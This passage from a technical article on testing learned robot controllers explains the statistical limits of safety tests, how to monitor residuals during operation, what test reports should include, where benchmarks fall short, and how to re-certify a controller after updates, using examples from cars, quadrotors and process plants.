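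Random tests are also poor at finding the worst disturbance. Suppose the pole starts at 0.9, the wind is uniform within ±0.15, and the motor pushes back at full strength until the tilt is within 0.75. As before, a steady gust of 0.15 breaks the limit on the third step, but random wind breaks it in fewer than one run in 10,000, so a test of 1,000 runs would probably find no failures. For a hard constraint, testers should therefore also search for the most harmful disturbances, since a single failure within the assumed bounds refutes the safety claim.

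### When a clean record no longer applies

A test result applies to one controller under one set of conditions. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* requires the test scenarios to be independent of the controller, so a designer who changes a controller after a failed test needs new scenarios. Trying many candidates also weakens the result. If 20 controllers each violate a limit in 0.3% of runs, each has a 5% chance of completing a 1,000-run test without a violation. If their tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

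Continued learning changes the controller itself, and a better model doesn't necessarily mean fewer violations. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that must stop within a distance D. Its controller estimates the braking deceleration θ as the average θ̂ of n noisy measurements, then enters at the highest speed that seems safe, √(2Dθ̂). The actual stopping distance is

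Dθ̂/θ,

which exceeds D whenever the estimate is too high. With symmetric noise, that happens half the time, however large n is. The overruns shrink as the estimate improves, but they don't become rarer. Preventing them over a whole run requires a margin below the estimate that is valid at all times simultaneously.

A controller that is safe in one test may not be safe under other conditions. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains policies to avoid collisions without a filter at run time. Thirteen versions, each with different training settings, all had a 0.0% collision rate in simulations with three agents and four obstacles. With 16 agents and two obstacles, their collision rates ranged from 1.3% to 36%, and the identical results from the first test could not be used to predict which versions would do better.

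A certificate can fail in the same way. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone, which flew at constant speed and heading in the training model. In the hardware test, the drone sometimes turned into the robot's path. When it did, the robot collided with it when using a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but avoided it when using the paper's own filter.

### Monitoring residuals while the machine runs

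The controller can compute a residual at every step and use it to check some of its assumptions. If the guarantee rests on a hard disturbance bound, a single residual outside the bound disproves that bound. For the pole, that alarm can come too late, so it helps to set a warning level inside the bound. If w̄ is 0.1 and no residual in testing exceeded 0.07, a residual of 0.08 leaves the guarantee intact but is a good reason to move the pole closer to upright.

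Testing a probabilistic bound requires counting how often the true values fall within it. In Tonini and colleagues' tests on a system with two state variables, one common family of Gaussian-process kernels predicted fairly accurately, but its nominal 95% intervals contained only about 34% of the true values. A rougher kernel predicted less accurately, but its intervals contained 74.5%. A monitor could detect such a failure quickly. If the intervals were correct and the misses independent, five or more misses in 20 steps would happen about 0.3% of the time. At 34% coverage, about 13 misses would be expected.

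Tonini and colleagues widen the intervals until they cover at least 95% of held-out data, and recompute this correction only between runs. The widening corrects coverage only in the regions that the held-out data come from.

A controller can also use recent data to adjust its filter. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) compares a short window of recent motion with 250,000 possible disturbance forces and picks the best fit. It kept a real quadrotor with a swinging payload safe, whereas a filter with a fixed nominal model violated the constraint.

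### What to report besides violations

Two controllers with no violations can differ greatly in how close they came to one. A useful test report therefore also includes:

- how often the safety layer intervened, and how large its corrections were;
- how many optimisations had no solution, ran out of time or needed slack, and what the controller did then;
- the smallest margin to each constraint;
- the longest computation time as well as the average, since a controller running at 250 steps per second has only 4 milliseconds per step;
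- performance compared with a controller that knows the true system, because a controller that barely moves the machine may be safe but useless.

The smallest safety margin recorded in a test can reveal a problem that a collision count misses. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes tests of a ground robot in ten random obstacle layouts. The learned safety value occasionally fell slightly below zero, the limit of the certified region, but the robot didn't collide because the designers had added a buffer around the obstacles.

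*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) is a good model for such reports. Its simulations measure how speed and acceleration limits affect obstacle clearance, tracking error, control effort, filter activity, and whether the optimisation has a solution.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Safety Gymnasium, the benchmark that Oh and colleagues used for their filtered cars, scores a policy by its reward and its accumulated safety cost. In the PointGoal tasks of its predecessor, Safety Gym, a robot incurs costs for hitting a vase, making a vase move too fast or entering a hazard zone. These scores work for comparing policies under a cost budget, but they don't measure how close a safe run came to a violation or how much the designer knew beforehand.

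Brunke and colleagues released safe-control-gym so that control and RL researchers could compare methods on the same simulated tasks, including balancing a cart-pole and flying a quadrotor. It measures control performance, data use and constraint violations, and users can add disturbances and model errors. These tests are closer to what is needed to support a hard safety claim, but a good score still comes from a finite set of simulations and doesn't verify a proof. Brunke and colleagues describe transfer to real systems as a separate research area.

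In their October 2026 tutorial, Schoellig and colleagues call for benchmarks that also compare required prior knowledge, sample use, computation time, robustness, safety and generalisation. Prior knowledge is especially important because a method given the true disturbance bound has an easier task than one that must estimate it.

They also found that only 38 of the 182 papers in their conference series (20.9%) had released code. They searched for links in abstracts and for GitHub repositories that cite a paper's preprint, then checked the results by hand. The search could have missed code published elsewhere. Reproducing a hardware result also requires the machine, its settings and the test data.

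### Three tests on real machines

Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER directly on a remote-controlled race car at 60 control steps per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Training started from a policy learned in a simulator and was repeated with five random seeds. The final reward was roughly twice that of the initial policy, and the measured cost met the constraint throughout. In a second experiment, the initial policy was trained on 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving, with similar results.

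This is strong evidence that the method works outside a simulator, because the car was learning during the test. But the cost assigned to hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so the car can bump tyres slowly and still stay within the budget. The results are also averages over seeds. Even if all five training runs stayed within the budget, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another run would exceed it would be 45%.

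*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a learned reachability filter on a full-size car. A human driver tried to race around an oval with 20-metre straights and turns of 12-metre radius, while the filter adjusted the steering and torque. The car stayed within the track edges. The filter changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) and slowed the car before turns. It took about 3 milliseconds per step.

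In one turn, the driver steered too little. In a simulation using the driver's own inputs, the car left the track, which suggests the filter prevented a violation. But the simulation used the same vehicle model that produced the filter's training data, so it isn't an independent check. The filter also has no exact certificate. The safe set of this eight-state model is too hard to compute, so Dallas and colleagues judged their networks against a larger learned network. In simulation, the failure rate fell with longer training, but only to 8%. A lap of about 115 metres takes roughly ten seconds, so testing for one violation in a million laps would take nearly a year of continuous driving.

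*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three quadrotor flights of about 5.5 metres among nine cylindrical obstacles. The barrier-function filter, which uses a physical model and no learning, ran at 250 steps per second on the onboard computer and steered the vehicle around the obstacles. This shows the filter is fast enough for real flight, but three flights without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate of 63% at 95% confidence. Tonini and colleagues' evidence for process plants is weaker still, because their three-tank water system is a simulation.

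### Re-certifying after an update

Updating the policy doesn't affect the proof if the safety layer, its model and its uncertainty set stay fixed. If learning changes the layer, the designer has to check the proof again and repeat any tests that depended on the old version.

Retesting a controller after every update soon requires a large number of runs. Suppose a controller is updated 100 times, and the designer wants 95% confidence that every version violates a limit in at most 0.3% of runs. Splitting the 5% error probability equally gives each version 0.05%. Each version then needs about 2,530 runs without a violation, or 253,000 in total.

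*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) automates a test of this kind. Each time the controller replans, it simulates every candidate policy on independent samples and accepts only those whose upper bound on the failure rate is low enough, after correcting for the number of candidates. This makes frequent testing practical, but the result is only as reliable as the distribution the samples come from. The error probability also applies to each replanning step separately, so the chance of at least one error grows over a run.

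The designer could reuse some old simulations. If an update changes the pole's policy only at tilts above 0.8, and 950 of 1,000 simulated runs never exceeded that tilt, those runs would be identical under the new policy with the same wind. The designer would need to repeat only the other 50. But an update to a neural network usually changes its output at least slightly at almost every state. And if the old runs influenced the update, they are not independent of the updated controller, so the binomial bound doesn't apply. An open question is how to reuse most of a test after each update while maintaining a valid error bound for a controller that keeps learning.
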